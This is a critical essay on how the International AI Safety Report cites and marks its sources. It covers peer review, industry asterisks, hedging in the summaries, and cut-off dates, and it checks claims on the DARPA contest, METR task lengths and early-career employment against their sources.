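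Influence is also a poor guide to truth, since other researchers may cite a paper mainly because it is wrong. The Report also adds to a preprint's influence by citing it, because other authors will notice what a government-backed assessment cites. By the next edition, the preprint may pass a test it would have failed before. I would still keep the indicator, because scientists who use a method heavily have many chances to discover its faults, but it makes more sense as a small point in favour of an old source than as a point against a new one.

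The list also omits whether other researchers have repeated the result, whether the data and code are public, and whether the authors stood to gain from their findings. A company could describe its methods clearly, admit some limitations and answer objections politely, while publishing only the tests that went well. Such a document could still look good on five of the six indicators.

### Four references put to the test

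Four references from the 2026 Report show how the indicators work on real sources. The strongest candidate is "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (reference 98), a 2025 paper from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. "The Length of Time Spent Training Notable Models Is Growing" (reference 59) is a 2024 web page from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Reference 67 is a 2024 blog post from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, about monitoring AI systems after their release. Reference 39* is the home page of Manus, an AI agent made by a company of the same name.

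A reader checking one of the Report's sources against the rule will start with its entry in the reference list and the sentence it supports. The table shows how much the reader can determine from these two.

| Source | What the 2026 Report cites it for | In its favour | Doubtful or still to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR paper (98) | An estimate of how fast AI agents are improving at software tasks | Original; a full paper has room for methods, objections and limitations | Quality of the methods; influence after less than nine months | Suitable as evidence if the methods hold up |
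| Epoch AI page (59) | Pre-training a model takes weeks or months | Original, if Epoch AI collected the data | Methods and limitations; a short page is unlikely to cover earlier research in depth | Good enough for such a modest claim |
| Ada Lovelace Institute post (67) | Developers often monitor and improve their systems after release | May discuss earlier research and objections well | Whether it has any data on what developers do | Doubtful for a claim about what is common |
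| Manus home page (39*) | No claim; it identifies a product | Indicators do not apply | Indicators do not apply | Suitable only for identification |

METR's paper needs the most scrutiny because the Report takes a number from it, a doubling in the complexity of the tasks about every seven months. Policymakers may well project that number into the future, and a small flaw in the method could then become a large error, so the methods and limitations deserve a much closer reading here than the other indicators do. The entry also shows why labels are a poor guide, since it presents the paper as a METR report but links to arXiv, making it both an institute report and a preprint. Under a tier system somebody would have to decide which label counts, whereas the indicators can be applied without that decision.

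The Report relies much less on Epoch AI's page, which it cites only for the statement that pre-training takes weeks or months, not for its title's claim that training times are growing. Even if Epoch AI's figures were wrong by a third, the statement would probably still be true, so a short page with a clear account of its data is enough to support it. The main drawback is that the page could change, and the reference entry gives only a year and a link, not the date the writers accessed it.

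The Ada Lovelace Institute's post is a harder case. It is cited for a claim about what developers "often" do, and the natural evidence for that would be a survey of developers or a comparison of their published practices. The post may well be thoughtful and honest, and meet most of the indicators, without containing either kind of evidence. Its title, "Safe beyond Sale", suggests an argument about what ought to happen. If the post draws on someone else's survey, the writers could have cited that survey directly.

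The 2025 Report had already stated that pre-training takes weeks or months, and had described how developers monitor their systems after release, in nearly the same words but without references. For the 2026 Report, the writers added references 59 and 67, citing Epoch AI's page for one statement and the blog post for the other, where they also inserted the word "often". This is an improvement because readers now have something to check, but it suggests that the writers already believed the statements and then looked for sources. The indicators do little to prevent this, because they help a writer judge whether a document is good, not whether it is the right source for a particular sentence.

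Contributors also had links to both organisations. Anson Ho of Epoch AI was in the writing group, and the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed a draft. Merlin Stein, apparently one of the post's two authors, was an informal reviewer. Such links are hard to avoid when a report needs expert writers in a small field. The contributor lists disclose them, but readers have to compare those lists with the references to notice, and the six indicators do not cover such links.

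### Sources that only identify a product

The Manus home page is a company's page about its own product. It would fail almost any test of scientific quality, and nobody would expect it to discuss objections. Citing it is still reasonable because readers need such a page to know which product the writers mean, though paragraph 9, taken literally, would forbid it. When a source is cited to identify a product, the useful questions are whether the page is official and whether the link leads to the right product.

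The 2026 Report gets the second of these wrong. The home page appears in a table of examples of general-purpose AI, beside an agent called The AI Scientist-v2. That entry has three references, but only one is about The AI Scientist-v2. The other two are for Manus and Google DeepMind's Project Mariner, which the table doesn't name. Probably an earlier draft listed all three agents, and somebody deleted two names but left their references. The slip is harmless, but checking the quality of sources won't catch errors in how the writers attach them to the text.

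A few pages later, the writers do make a claim about Manus, calling it a popular agent that can search the web, develop software and buy things online. They cite a different source for this, a 2025 arXiv preprint by Shen and colleagues (reference 90). The indicators do apply here, and the methods matter most. If Shen and colleagues tested Manus themselves, the preprint is independent evidence of what the agent can do. If they mostly repeated the company's description, citing them adds little to citing the company and hides where the information came from. The preprint's title, which describes the rise of Manus as a "Fully Autonomous Digital Agent", is a reason to check which they did.

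A scientifically stronger source is not always better for identifying a product. The same table lists two video generators, Pika and Runway, and cites a journal article that compares them. Even if the article is sound, it identifies the products no better than the companies' own pages do.

One document can also serve both purposes. In the table of examples, the writers cite Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5 to identify the image generator Gemini 2.5 Flash, and later they cite it as evidence that leading models score over 80 per cent on a test of graduate-level science. The document only has to show that the product exists for the first use, but it needs a clear account of how the company ran the test for the second. A writer who had approved it for the table would therefore have to read it again before citing it for the score.

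## Marking sources that come from AI companies

The 2026 Report lists Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5 as reference 14*, where the asterisk marks an industry source. The Report puts no other mark on its references, and no edition defines the asterisk as showing whether a work has been reviewed. Readers can easily assume that it does, because many of the marked sources are system cards, which have not been peer reviewed.

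The mark adds information about the authors' employers, which the entries in the reference list don't give. An entry does name the outlet, so a reader can already tell an arXiv paper from an article in *Nature*. If a paper has more than 18 authors, Bengio and colleagues print only the first 17 and the last. A reader who wants to know how many authors work for a company has to open the paper and count.

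The asterisk also appears beside reference numbers in the text, where it is most useful. The Second Key Update says that developers use safety cases or similar analysis to justify their safeguards, citing 41*, 172* and 173*. A reader can see at once that all the evidence comes from industry, which is reasonable for a claim about what developers do. The next paragraph cites an unmarked OECD analysis of 20 organisations, which found that few of them disclose their full methods.

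### How the definition has changed

A note at the top of each list defines the asterisk. A reference can get one because of its publisher or its authors' employers.

| List | Publisher | Share of authors from companies | Papers to which the share applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, May 2024 | An AI company | At least 50% | Preprints |
| 2025 Report, January 2025 | A for-profit AI company | At least 50% | Preprints |
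| Second Key Update, November 2025 | An AI company | At least 50% | Preprints |
| 2026 Report, February 2026 | A for-profit AI company | More than half | All papers |

The Interim Report's definition does not require a company to be for-profit. The 2025 Report adds that requirement for both publishers and employers. The Second Key Update applies it only to employers, and the 2026 Report applies it to both again.

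The note in the UK government's 2025 Report is also the most cautious. According to it, the classification relies only on the affiliations printed in the publications and should not be considered exhaustive. The other three notes have no such warning, although the method is unlikely to have become more thorough between them.

Under the older wording, a preprint gets an asterisk if at least half of its authors work for AI companies. Under the 2026 wording, it gets one if more than half do. The two rules differ only when exactly half of the authors work for AI companies.

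If two of a preprint's four authors work for a company, the share is 50 per cent, so the preprint gets a mark under the 2025 wording but not under the 2026 wording. If three do, it gets a mark under both. A preprint with five authors can't be split evenly, so it needs three company authors under either rule. With 18 authors, the minimum number of company authors rises from nine to ten.

Ties are mainly a problem for papers with few authors. If every possible number of company authors were equally likely, a paper with two authors would be tied one time in three, a paper with four authors one time in five, and a paper with 18 authors one time in 19. Real ties are probably rarer, since many company papers have only company authors. Only a tied paper would show whether the writers moved the threshold or just rephrased it, so it is hard to tell which they did.

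The 2026 note also began counting authors' employers for "papers" in general, where earlier it had counted them only for preprints. A company team's article in a journal or at a conference should therefore now carry the asterisk too. This change should have had a much larger effect than the other one, but the references don't follow it.

### Company papers without an asterisk

Four entries from the 2026 list show how the mark works. One is OpenAI's "GPT-5 System Card". Another is the ICML conference paper on PaLM-E, a model that combines language, images and robot control. The other two cover Mobile ALOHA, a cheap system for teaching robots to move around and use two arms, and CellFM, a model trained on gene activity in 100 million human cells.

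| | Cited from a company or a preprint server | Cited from a journal or conference |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly company authors | "GPT-5 System Card" (7*) | PaLM-E (26) |
| Mainly university authors | Mobile ALOHA (23) | CellFM (29) |

The list gives no affiliations, so the table's rows are based on where these teams are known to have worked. PaLM-E came mostly from Google and Mobile ALOHA from Stanford University. CellFM seems to have come mostly from academics, but its place in the table is less certain.

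Only one of the four boxes has an asterisk. In the text of the Report, a citation number without an asterisk could stand for a company's conference paper, a university preprint or an article in *Nature Communications*. Mobile ALOHA may have passed review since its authors posted it, but readers could not tell from the Report's use of asterisks.

Under the 2026 wording, PaLM-E should have an asterisk, and so should "Attention Is All You Need" (43), the paper that introduced the transformer. Six of its eight authors (75 per cent) gave Google as their employer. Among the first 115 references, none cited from a journal or conference proceedings has an asterisk. Bengio and colleagues seem to have kept applying the earlier rule after rewriting the note.

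The clearest evidence comes from "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words", a paper about using transformers to recognise images. The writers cite the ICLR conference version without an asterisk in the Interim Report (34) and the arXiv version with one in the 2026 Report (47*). Both versions have the same authors, with the same employers. The writers evidently regard this as a company paper, and left it unmarked in 2024 only because they cited the conference version.

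DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is a similar case. The Second Key Update cites the company's *Nature* paper on its R1 model without a mark (59), while the 2026 Report cites the company's arXiv paper on a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with one (12*). The R1 entry was correct under the wording in force in November 2025, but a reader who compares the two documents might reasonably conclude that DeepSeek's staff wrote only the later paper.

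I don't find the case for the older rule convincing. The argument is that once outside referees have read a company's paper, the reader is no longer relying on the company alone, so a warning is less necessary. But conference review is a rough filter, and referees usually can't repeat an experiment on a model that only the company can run. The company also has the same interest in the result after acceptance as before, and acceptance at NeurIPS doesn't tell the reader who employs the authors.

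The older rule also makes the asterisk harder to interpret. In practice, the asterisk means something close to "from a company and not cited from a reviewed outlet", which doesn't match any of the notes. The 2026 definition is simpler and more useful, and the writers only need to apply it.

### Errors in the marking

Some references apparently have an asterisk by mistake. In the 2025 Report, the Open Source Initiative's draft definition of open source AI has one (36*). The Initiative is a non-profit organisation that maintains the definition of open source software, so it does not meet the condition added in that edition.

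Another entry in that list, *Embers of Autoregression* (42*), probably has its asterisk by mistake. This 2023 preprint by McCoy, Yao, Friedman, Hardy and Griffiths came from Princeton University, as far as I know. A 2024 preprint by the same five people, on OpenAI's o1 model, has no asterisk (40). A preprint with five authors needs three from companies to reach 50 per cent, so the two entries could both be right only if at least three of the five worked for companies in 2023 and at most two did in 2024.

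Wrongly marking a paper as coming from an AI company can mislead readers about why it was written. *Embers of Autoregression*, for example, traces many weaknesses of language models to their training to predict the next word. If academics wrote it but it is marked as company work, some readers may trust it too much, as an admission against the company's interest, and others may suspect the company of disparaging a competitor.

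The 2026 list has similar problems. OpenScholar (36*), a system that summarises scientific papers, has an asterisk even though it appears to come mainly from the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The institute's language model OLMo 2 (101) has none, although the two preprints share several authors. Octo, a model for controlling robots, has an asterisk in both full editions (19* in 2025 and 24* in 2026), but most of its authors seem to have worked at universities, with a few at Google DeepMind.

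Some asterisks are also missing. The Second Key Update cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 41* in the text but lists it as 41 in the references. The 2026 Report lists the same card as 2*. The omission does little harm because the entry names Anthropic as both author and publisher. A missing asterisk would be much harder to notice on a preprint with many authors and no company in its title.

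The 2025 Report warns that its marks are not exhaustive, which covers missing marks but not marks on the wrong sources.

Some of the odd cases may be disagreements about categories more than mistakes, since none of the four notes defines "AI company". In the Interim Report, an announcement by Talen Energy, an electricity company that was selling a data centre campus, has an asterisk (141*). Talen is not an AI company in any ordinary sense, but it profits when AI companies build data centres, which may be why somebody marked the announcement. A McKinsey report on semiconductors in the same list has no asterisk (144). A McKinsey survey of how businesses use AI does have one in the 2026 Report (93*), perhaps because McKinsey published it through QuantumBlack, its AI consultancy.

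The writers could avoid most of these problems by publishing with the references a list of the organisations they class as for-profit AI companies. Readers could then check doubtful marks. To make the list, the writers would also have to decide once whether chip makers, cloud providers and consultancies count, instead of deciding each time such a source comes up.

The 2026 Report lists the paper on The AI Scientist-v2 as a publication of Sakana AI, a Japanese company, but links to arXiv (37*). Because the entry names a company as the publisher, the paper qualifies for an asterisk regardless of who wrote it. If the Report's writers had formatted the entry as an ordinary preprint, they would have had to count how many of the paper's authors worked for AI companies. The format could therefore decide whether a paper with a minority of company authors gets an asterisk.

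### What an author count misses

Many AI researchers work for a university and a company at the same time, and none of the notes explains how to count them. For example, "Deep Learning", the 2015 *Nature* article by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, has no mark in the 2026 Report (42). When it appeared, LeCun worked for both Facebook and New York University, and Hinton for both Google and the University of Toronto. Bengio, who now chairs the Report, was at the Université de Montréal.

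If a part-time company post counts in full, two of the three authors (67 per cent) came from companies, and the article qualifies under the 2026 wording. If each part-time post counts as half, the company share is one author out of three, or 33 per cent, and the article doesn't qualify. The same list includes "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network", a preprint that Hinton wrote in the same year with two colleagues at Google, which does have an asterisk (80*). The difference probably has more to do with the article's publication in *Nature* than with how anyone counts part-time posts.

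An author count also treats every author alike. A preprint could have 20 authors, nine of whom work for the company whose model it tests. Those nine might include the people who designed the test and wrote up the results, while the other 11 are academics who each checked a few answers. Only 45 per cent of the authors would be company employees, so the preprint would get no asterisk under any of the definitions, even though the company controlled the test's design and the write-up.

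Financial ties to a company can create the same problem even when none of a paper's authors work there. A university group may depend on a company's grant or free computing power, but its preprint will still look academic to anyone who checks only the authors' employers. Authors may also own shares in the company, do paid consulting for it or be about to start a job there. Many journals ask authors to declare such interests, but a preprint may contain no declaration, which would leave the Report's writers with nothing to check.

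Outside researchers can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The developer may choose which version they see, how long they have and what they can publish. Even without formal conditions, a group that wants to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Tests by outsiders are still often the best evidence available, but a reader would want to know about the arrangement, and the asterisk cannot show it.

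The asterisk also doesn't distinguish between a company's claims about its own product and its other research. The "GPT-5 System Card" is marked because OpenAI is describing a model that it sells. The Second Key Update gives the same mark to a preprint whose title includes the claim that language models' defences "Are Not Robust" to persistent human attackers (38*). Company researchers who report that safeguards fail are in a very different position from a company that vouches for its own safeguards. A reader who discounts all marked sources equally will dismiss some of the most useful evidence that industry produces.

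In some of these cases, the writers can add a few words beside an important claim to state that a developer tested its own model, or that an outside group tested it with the developer's permission. This tells the reader more than a symbol could, but it takes up space, so it is practical only for sources that support a major finding. For other sources, an author count has the advantage that two people who apply it carefully should get the same answer, provided they have agreed how to count authors who hold two posts.

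### A second mark for unreviewed work

The Report could add another symbol, such as a dagger (†), to references that have not been peer reviewed. Each box in the table above would then have its own label, with both symbols for the system card, only the asterisk for PaLM-E, only the dagger for Mobile ALOHA, and neither for CellFM. This would most help readers of the main text, who see only a number and have to turn to the back of the Report to learn that a claim rests on a preprint. The case for a dagger is stronger now that the 2026 Report has dropped the introductory warning that some sources were unreviewed.

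Adding daggers accurately would take a lot of work. An arXiv reference isn't necessarily unreviewed, as "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" shows, so the writers would have to search for a published version of each paper. They couldn't rely on arXiv's own records, because Lin and colleagues found that these omit many published versions. At two minutes per search, every thousand references would take about 33 hours. A team of more than 30 people could manage that, but much of the work would fall in the last weeks before publication, when references are still changing.

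Reference 57 in the 2026 Report is a 2023 preprint in which Longpre and 16 co-authors examine the licences of datasets used to train AI. Reference 104, a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, has the same 17 authors and a very similar title, so it is almost certainly the published version. If the Report's writers went by outlet, they would confuse readers by putting a dagger on reference 57 but not on reference 104. They could avoid this by citing only the published version, which would be good practice anyway.

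Other sources do not fit neatly into either category. Conference workshops often review papers, but usually less strictly than the conferences themselves. Senior advisers and a panel of government nominees reviewed the 2025 Report (reference 50 in the 2026 Report), but no journal did. Under a strict definition of peer review, it would get the same dagger as the Ada Lovelace Institute's blog post (67).

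I worry most that readers would rely too heavily on the absence of a dagger, perhaps taking it as a guarantee of quality despite the inconsistency in peer review that the NeurIPS experiments found. A system card with both symbols might also look doubly suspect, even where the writers cite it only to identify a model. A dagger would be worth the effort only with a note explaining that it records how a source was published and doesn't rate its quality.

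An easier first step would be to tell readers, in a sentence at the head of the list, that the asterisk concerns only employers and that many unmarked references are preprints. This would correct the most likely misunderstanding without anyone having to search for published versions, though it would not help people who never look at the references.

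## Wording claims to match the strength of the evidence

Readers who don't check the reference list for asterisks have to judge the evidence from the wording of the text. Under the 2024 principles, the writers should acknowledge the limits of their evidence in that text. In the 2026 Report they do this by naming who produced a finding, describing the study, hedging, reporting disagreement and listing what researchers still don't know, though they do some of these much better than others.

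### Naming the researchers and the study

Bengio and colleagues sometimes name the organisation behind a finding. For example, they attribute to OpenAI the estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, so a reader can see that the company was studying its own users. Elsewhere they write only that "one AI developer" reported an intrusion in which attackers had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and a reader has to check the reference to learn that the developer was Anthropic.

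This vagueness matters most in the section on biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues cite a recent uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without one. They report that AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, but they don't mention that the source is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Readers should know who published the result, even when a company reports danger in its own model.

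Sometimes the unnamed researchers include the Report's own writers. In a box on tampering (secretly interfering with an AI system's development), "some researchers" fear that a small group could gain covert influence over powerful models. The cited source is a report by three people, two of whom, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, belong to the 2026 Report's writing group.

The writers are better at describing studies. They say that one finding comes from a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants and another from a small study of 17 educators. The best example is a table of seven experiments on whether AI can change people's beliefs or behaviour. It gives the number of participants (from 108 to 76,977), the size of the effect, any comparison with human persuaders, and notes on each study. The table shows that four of the seven had no human comparison. In the experiment with real propaganda,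 the AI text moved opinion by 21.2 percentage points and the human text by 23. The writers keep the main caveat in the executive summary, where they limit the claim to "experimental settings".

### Hedging without a scale

No edition of the Report appears to include a confidence scale that defines words such as "likely". The opening pages of the 2025 and 2026 Reports, where a reader would look for one, have none. Climate assessments define such terms, but a reader of the Report has to guess whether "likely" means 60 per cent or 95 per cent.

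The writers come closest to using a scale in a table on cyber threats. They judge it "very likely" that AI contributed to the rise in phishing, because the work is clearly within AI's capabilities and several sources report that multiple attackers use it. They write "likely" for influence operations, where the only reason they give is reports of use. They think AI's contribution to data theft was limited. The reasons are more useful than the labels because readers can dispute them. However, most of the reports on phishing come from Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Fortinet, which sell protection against such attacks.

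The strength of a claim can also vary within a few pages. In the section on AI-generated content, the writers report that one study "estimated" that 96 per cent of deepfake videos are pornographic, but they introduce the same figure with "Studies show" in the box of key points at the start of the section.

Their statements about disagreement are just as uneven. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent, and skilled general forecasters gave 8 per cent, so the reader knows how far apart the groups are. But the writers head two lists of what AI can and cannot do with "Most experts agree" without citing a survey or any other source. In the box on tampering, they write that "other researchers" expect security measures to be enough. Their only source is an institute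 report that they also cite, one sentence earlier, for the more worrying view. That institute report may discuss both views, but readers can't tell whether two groups of researchers disagree or one author was presenting both sides.

### Evidence gaps

In his foreword to the UK government's 2025 Report, Bengio lists highlighting evidence gaps as one of the changes since the Interim Report. The 2026 Report also describes such gaps. Its section on cyberattacks explains that evidence of attackers using AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. It adds that a model may score too high on tests of hacking skill because its training data included the test questions, or too low because the testers failed to bring out its full ability. The section on jobs warns that most studies rely on "exposure", a measure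 of how far AI could affect a job's tasks, because data on who actually uses AI is scarce.

These passages describe gaps in the evidence on a subject rather than weaknesses in individual sources, and neither mentions peer review. A reader learns that economists lack good data, but not that a particular figure comes from a single manuscript that no journal has accepted.

The 2026 Report's introduction separates risks with robust evidence from risks known mainly from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This division is useful as a first warning, particularly for loss of control, where today's systems lack the capabilities that would make the risk real. But it has a similar limitation, because it sorts whole risks, and the evidence for one risk can be strong on one point and weak on another. For example, there is robust evidence that criminals use deepfakes, but the Report states that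 there are no reliable statistics on how often this happens or how much harm it does. The Report also places cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the well-evidenced risks, but describes it as unclear whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks.

### Three claims from summary to source

The gap between wording and evidence is easiest to see in individual claims. The three below come from the list of key developments and the executive summary at the start of the 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues. None of their main sources has an asterisk.

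| Claim in February 2026 | Main sources | Peer review shown in the reference | Study design |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a competition | Government press release; winning team's preprint | No | Contest to find planted flaws |
| Agents reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour | Research organisation's report, hosted on arXiv | No | Tests on 170 tasks |
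| Demand fell for early-career workers in some exposed occupations | University institute's paper; two manuscripts on SSRN, a preprint server for social science | No | Comparisons of employment and hiring over time |

#### The 77 per cent claim

The International AI Safety Report states in its executive summary that an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) "present in real software". The key points of its cyberattack section add that this put the agent in the top 5 per cent of over 400 mostly human teams.

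The writers are more careful in the body of the section. They identify the contest as the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They explain that the systems also had conventional security tools, and that the 77 per cent refers to vulnerabilities the organisers had introduced. They cite a DARPA press release, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and a preprint in which the winning team describes its own system. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, that team came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and Korean universities, so it is unclear whether the preprint should have an asterisk.

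Even the careful version is almost certainly wrong about the number of systems. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research contributed to another finalist's entry, attributes the 77 per cent to all seven finalists collectively. The Record also reports that the competitors together found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. If 54 was 77 per cent, the organisers had planted about 70. One system could have reached that score only by finding every planted flaw that any of the other six found. DARPA (2024) had also combined all the teams' results for the semifinal, reporting 22 vulnerabilities found and 15 patched.

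The executive summary also leaves out that the organisers planted the flaws in modified copies of open-source programs, as Cybersecurity Dive explains. This changes the meaning of the percentage, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities real software contains or can calculate what share of them an AI system has found. The finalists did find 18 real, previously unknown flaws, according to the ACTION AI Institute, but that number can't be expressed as a percentage of the total.

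The ranking among 400 teams seems to come from a different contest. CyberScoop reports that the finalists came from a field of 90 teams, and all of them competed with automated systems.

The contest produced good evidence. The organisers knew where they had put the flaws, and in the semifinal they scored the entries with a public algorithm and verified the results. Most referees can't check a preprint that thoroughly. However, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and $350,000 in credits for their models, The Record reports. Newer systems for finding vulnerabilities, such as Claude Mythos, have appeared since February, though the contest's tools are much cheaper to run, according to a later article in Cybersecurity Dive.

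#### The half-hour coding claim

The International AI Safety Report says in its key developments that AI agents can complete tasks "reliably", but the chapter gives the success rate behind this claim as 80 per cent. An agent that fails one time in five isn't reliable in the ordinary sense, and the report adds that this rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions.

The figure comes from METR's paper on long tasks. METR assembled 170 research and software engineering tasks, from bug fixes that take minutes to new features that take days, and measured each task's length by the time human professionals need. It then looked for the task length at which agents succeed at a chosen rate. The limit in the 2026 Report is 20 to 30 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate. At 50 per cent, it is about two and a half hours, at least five times as long. Success falls below 25 per cent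 for tasks of four hours.

The previous year's limit of under 10 minutes fits METR's seven-month doubling time, which lengthens the tasks in a year by a factor of

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

and 30 minutes divided by 3.3 is about 9 minutes.

The writers also warn in the chapter that METR's tasks may overstate progress because they lack the "messy" features of real work, such as incomplete information. On the key developments page, they keep the word "some" and add that AI still fails at some seemingly simple tasks, but they don't mention the 80 per cent figure, the artificial tasks or METR.

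The chapter's writers state that "large-scale evaluations" confirm how badly agents cope with long tasks, but both references are to METR, so the confirmation comes from a single organisation. METR posted its original paper in March 2025, before developers released many of that year's strongest models. The Report's latest figures therefore probably come from METR's later updates, and a reader who follows the reference to the original paper may not find them. As of December 2026, the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the figures are also out of date.

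#### The early-career claim

According to the executive summary, early evidence "shows no effect on overall employment", but there are some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some AI-exposed occupations, "such as writing". Both halves of this cautious-sounding sentence differ from the chapter.

According to the chapter, studies from Denmark and the United States found "no discernible relationship" between AI and overall employment. Failing to detect an effect is a weaker finding than showing there is none, especially when the studies measure AI use indirectly. The Danish source is peer-reviewed, but its title is about who uses ChatGPT, so it may be the wrong paper to cite for a finding about employment.

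The evidence on young workers comes from three manuscripts. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford, and separately Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, found that employment in AI-exposed US jobs fell for younger workers after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady or rose for older ones. Klein Teeselink found that highly exposed British firms slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. Comparing age groups in the same kinds of job helps rule out a general decline in those jobs, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Employers may cut junior hiring first for other reasons, and studies published since February still disagree about AI's role.

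The evidence on writing comes from a separate group of studies. One working paper found that, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on an online freelance platform had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. A journal article also found a drop in demand for freelance writing and translation. As the chapter describes them, neither study is about early-career workers. The chapter seems to combine a finding about young employees with one about freelance writers of any age, and none of the studies it describes supports the combination.

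The International AI Safety Report keeps the qualifiers "early evidence" and "some signs", which fairly signal that the findings are tentative. It is also right to report stable overall employment alongside a decline among young workers, since both can be true. Chandar wrote one of the papers that found no overall effect and co-wrote one that found the decline.

### What a reader of the summary can tell

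Someone who reads only the opening pages cannot tell which of these claims rest on unreviewed work, because the key developments and the executive summary contain no reference numbers and therefore no asterisks. The wording gives a few clues about the evidence, though none for the coding claim. "Security analyses by AI companies" identifies who produced the evidence on cyberattacks, and "in one competition" describes the type of test. "Early evidence" suggests that a study is new, but a new study may have passed peer review.

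Noting that the sources were unreviewed would not have prevented the main errors. The writers introduced most of them while shortening the material. The summary presents DARPA's contest as a test of one agent, and its writers, not METR, chose the word "reliably". Comparing each sentence of the summary with the chapter and the original source would probably have caught these errors, and three pages would not take long to check.

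### Short summaries or full attribution

The argument for a short summary is that ministers will read it. The executive summary condenses about 130 pages into three, and each source named in the text leaves less room for findings. Many statements rest on several studies. The writers cite nine sources for the finding that AI-generated content can change people's opinions and behaviour, and a sentence naming them all would be hard to read. Names may not help ministers anyway, since someone who has never heard of METR learns little from seeing it mentioned.

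The reason to include attribution in every sentence is that officials copy sentences from summaries into briefings and speeches, without the chapter, the reference or the list of evidence gaps. A caveat is copied with the claim only if it is in the same sentence. Attribution also helps writers catch errors, because someone who has to write down who found something is more likely to notice that the draft has changed seven systems to one.

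Accurate wording need not take much space. The three claims could have read:

- In a US government contest, seven AI systems together found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in real software.
- METR, a research organisation, found that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on well-specified coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year ago.
- Early studies, mostly unreviewed, have detected no effect on overall employment but report falling employment among young workers in the most AI-exposed occupations.

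The original sentences total 67 words and these total 77. Lengthening every sentence that much would make the summary about 15 per cent longer, or roughly half a page, and most sentences don't need it. Naming the source is worth the space when a claim contains a number or depends on one study. For a general statement supported by many studies, a phrase such as "in laboratory experiments" is enough.

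## Handling results that arrive late or are withdrawn

An accurately worded claim can be out of date by the time the Report comes out, and its source can be discredited afterwards. The writers deal with late results by setting a cut-off date. They considered evidence published before 5 December 2024 for the 2025 Report and before December 2025 for the 2026 Report. The 2025 Report came out 55 days after its cut-off, and the 2026 Report came out 64 days after.

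In the 2025 Report, 5 December was also the last day of writing, so the rule admitted a paper posted on 4 December even though nobody had time to assess it.

### Why the date matters more for unreviewed work

By the time a peer-reviewed conference such as NeurIPS accepts a paper, the paper is already several months old and a few specialists have read it. A preprint or company announcement may be only a few hours old on the cut-off date and unread outside the team that wrote it.

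Unreviewed documents can also be hard to date. DeepSeek's (2026) model card for the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 gives 17 April 2026 as its publication date but 6 January 2026 as the date of its last update. Preprints have a similar problem because authors can replace them at any time. The arXiv links in the 2026 Report's reference list don't specify a version, so they lead to the latest one, which may include results from after the cut-off date.

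A fixed cutoff date has the advantage of treating all late results alike. Without one, the writers could keep adding new findings that suited a section's argument, and a company could time an announcement to get into the Report while its critics were still reading the details. The drawback is that the rule excludes important results along with trivial ones.

### The Chair's note on o3

This drawback became obvious within weeks of the first cut-off date. In December 2024, after the writing period had ended, OpenAI announced early test results for its new model, o3. The main text of the UK government's 2025 Report did not change, but Bengio added a two-page "Chair's note" before the key findings. Daggers beside five statements in the key findings and executive summary direct readers to it.

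Bengio wrote that o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and outperformed many human experts on some of them. On one abstract reasoning test, it achieved a result he had thought out of reach until recently. He took this as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and asked readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the Report's risk assessments were written.

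He also made clear that the public had no information about o3's real-world abilities, particularly on open-ended tasks, no evidence of its effects, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks.

Bengio therefore sensibly accepted a company's test scores as evidence of progress on tests, but not as evidence of practical ability or danger. He also made clear that the results were early and came from OpenAI. However, he called one of them a "breakthrough" without discussing whether anyone else had checked it. The caption to his chart of scores partly makes up for this, because it includes a warning that o3 had benefited from extra software and computing power, and cites both OpenAI and researchers who created some of the tests.

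Later figures for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics in the same chart, show why outside checks matter. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of about 25 per cent for o3. When Epoch AI, which runs the test, tried the released version of o3 in April 2025, it measured about 10 per cent, although both the model and the test conditions had changed since December. In October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best performance had risen from about 10 per cent at the start of the year to about 25 per cent. They had evidently not counted OpenAI's score, perhaps because o3 was still unreleased in January. Bengio's general conclusion was right, since progress did stay fast, but anyone who relied on the announced score would have put the best performance at 25 per cent about nine months earlier than the October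 account did.

The Chair's note suited a single late result that clearly stood out. The Report has no stated rule about which late results deserve one, and the 2026 Report doesn't include a Chair's note.

### A reference from after the 2026 cut-off date

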